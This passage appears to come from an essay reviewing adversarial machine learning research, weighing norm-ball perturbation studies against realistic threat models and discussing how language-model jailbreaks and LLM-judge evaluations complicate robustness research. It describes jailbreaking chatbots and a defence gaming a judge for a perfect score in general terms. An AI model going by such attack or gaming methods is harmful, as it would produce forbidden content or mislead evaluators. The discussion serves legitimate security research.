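Olsson argues that small changes are worth studying even if no attacker would use them, because they can prove a guarantee false. If somebody claims that a model will always recognise a clear picture of a cat, one slightly altered picture that the model gets wrong is enough to refute the claim. Carlini uses a similar example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which a small change makes a model label a cat as guacamole. He says that nobody is going to do this and that it isn't a real threat, but that it points to "something fundamental" about how easily models can fail in settings that do matter.

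This is a good reason to study small changes, but it doesn't justify an unlimited number of papers. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, so the thousandth adds almost nothing. Further work has to explain why the errors exist, find ways to remove them, or show that they occur in a new kind of model. Carlini proposes a similar standard in his slides, where he writes "I don't care if a defense is robust" and says he cares whether people learn something new from it.

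By that standard, even a broken defence can be worthwhile. Researchers learned from the failures of 2017 and 2018 to distinguish between a model without errors and one whose errors are hard for a particular algorithm to find. Schwinn and colleagues are harsher and think most of the broken defences contributed little measurable progress. The two opinions are close, since 18 failures could yield one useful lesson even if most of those papers added little.

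Carlini also thinks that studying real systems is a good way to learn something new. He asks whether each attack uses new ideas, targets a real system and assumes a realistic threat model, and ad blocking is apparently the example that meets all three conditions. Content filters and malware detectors raise questions that the toy problem leaves out, such as how to attack a model when attackers can make almost no queries and nobody outside the company knows how it processes its inputs. For malware, he writes that Lp perturbations "don't matter".

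Cullen and colleagues make the same case with an example from another field, differential privacy, which limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. Engineers building it into software had to deal with details the theory had left out, such as how computers round numbers. Researchers then found attacks that exploit rounding, and ways to prevent them. This practical work led to new theory, which weakens the argument that a field has to choose between realism and basic research.

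### Language models and the value of a clear problem

Since 2023, much of the research on adversarial attacks has moved from image classifiers to language models. A common subject is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its developer has forbidden. Researchers usually let the attacker write anything, so in this respect they now study the kind of attacker the 2018 critics asked for.

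Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues explain why the norm ball had no obvious successor. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack because the right label changes too. Researchers therefore needed a rule to keep the cat recognisable. But a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user writes, so there is no original input to preserve and no natural limit on what the attacker may write.

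They argue that the change has made problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. A program can check whether an image classifier's label is wrong, but somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and people without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge. A defence could then block every answer the judge considers harmful and get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

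Schwinn and colleagues describe a similar problem with testing the attacks. If an attacker can change an image without limit, any image classifier should fail, because the attacker can substitute a different picture. If a defence still appeared to work, researchers knew their test was flawed. They had no such check for language models in 2025. Automated attacks often failed even with no limit on the text, and skilled people did better than the algorithms, so a failed attack was little evidence that a model was safe.

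Benchmark scores can also reflect a developer's choices rather than a model's robustness. Schwinn and colleagues cite a test that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may copy text with no attack involved. An overall score then makes such a model look less robust when its developer only set different rules. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download, and comparing the results on shared leaderboards. They describe the old Lp limits as "tractable but incomplete".

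Neither paper says that norm balls describe real attackers. Rando and colleagues cite the 2018 critique and call norm robustness necessary but not sufficient, which is the minimum-requirement reply. They regret losing a problem on which researchers could compare methods and measure progress. They also report the opposing view that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented a toy version of the jailbreak, for example by letting the attacker add only a short prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly preferred to study the full problem.

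The history of image classifiers only partly supports the call for clearer problems. The standard rules were about as precise as a research problem can be, with a fixed budget, known data and a numerical score. Researchers still published many defences that didn't work, although the clear rules made it possible to discover those failures. A preference for precise problems also doesn't favour the norm ball in particular, since a fixed grid of rotations or a list of held-out attacks can be just as precise.

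Rando and colleagues propose that papers say whether they study a real security weakness or try to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge them accordingly. An attack on a real product can be valuable without an exact definition of the harm, as long as the harm is clear and immediate. Scientific work should use problems that researchers can state formally, as norm-ball research did. Gilmer and colleagues similarly asked researchers in 2018 to either use a realistic threat model or give a reason other than security for their work. Critics and people who still value norm balls now largely agree on this, and differ mainly over how much effort the toy problem deserves.

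Both sides can cite the limited progress on the toy problem. Rando and colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved" after a decade. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy was still well below what Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate implies for a model that always agreed with people. A critic can take this gap as a reason to put the effort elsewhere. Rando and colleagues conclude instead that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving the broader ones.

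That inference is reasonable if the goal is a model that withstands every attack, because errors on small changes would then count as failures too. It is less convincing for practical security, where a partial solution may be enough. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a spam filter to handle misspelled words, but it could still make mistakes in the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had a perfect spam filter years later, but they consider the work worthwhile because spammers were misspelling words at the time.
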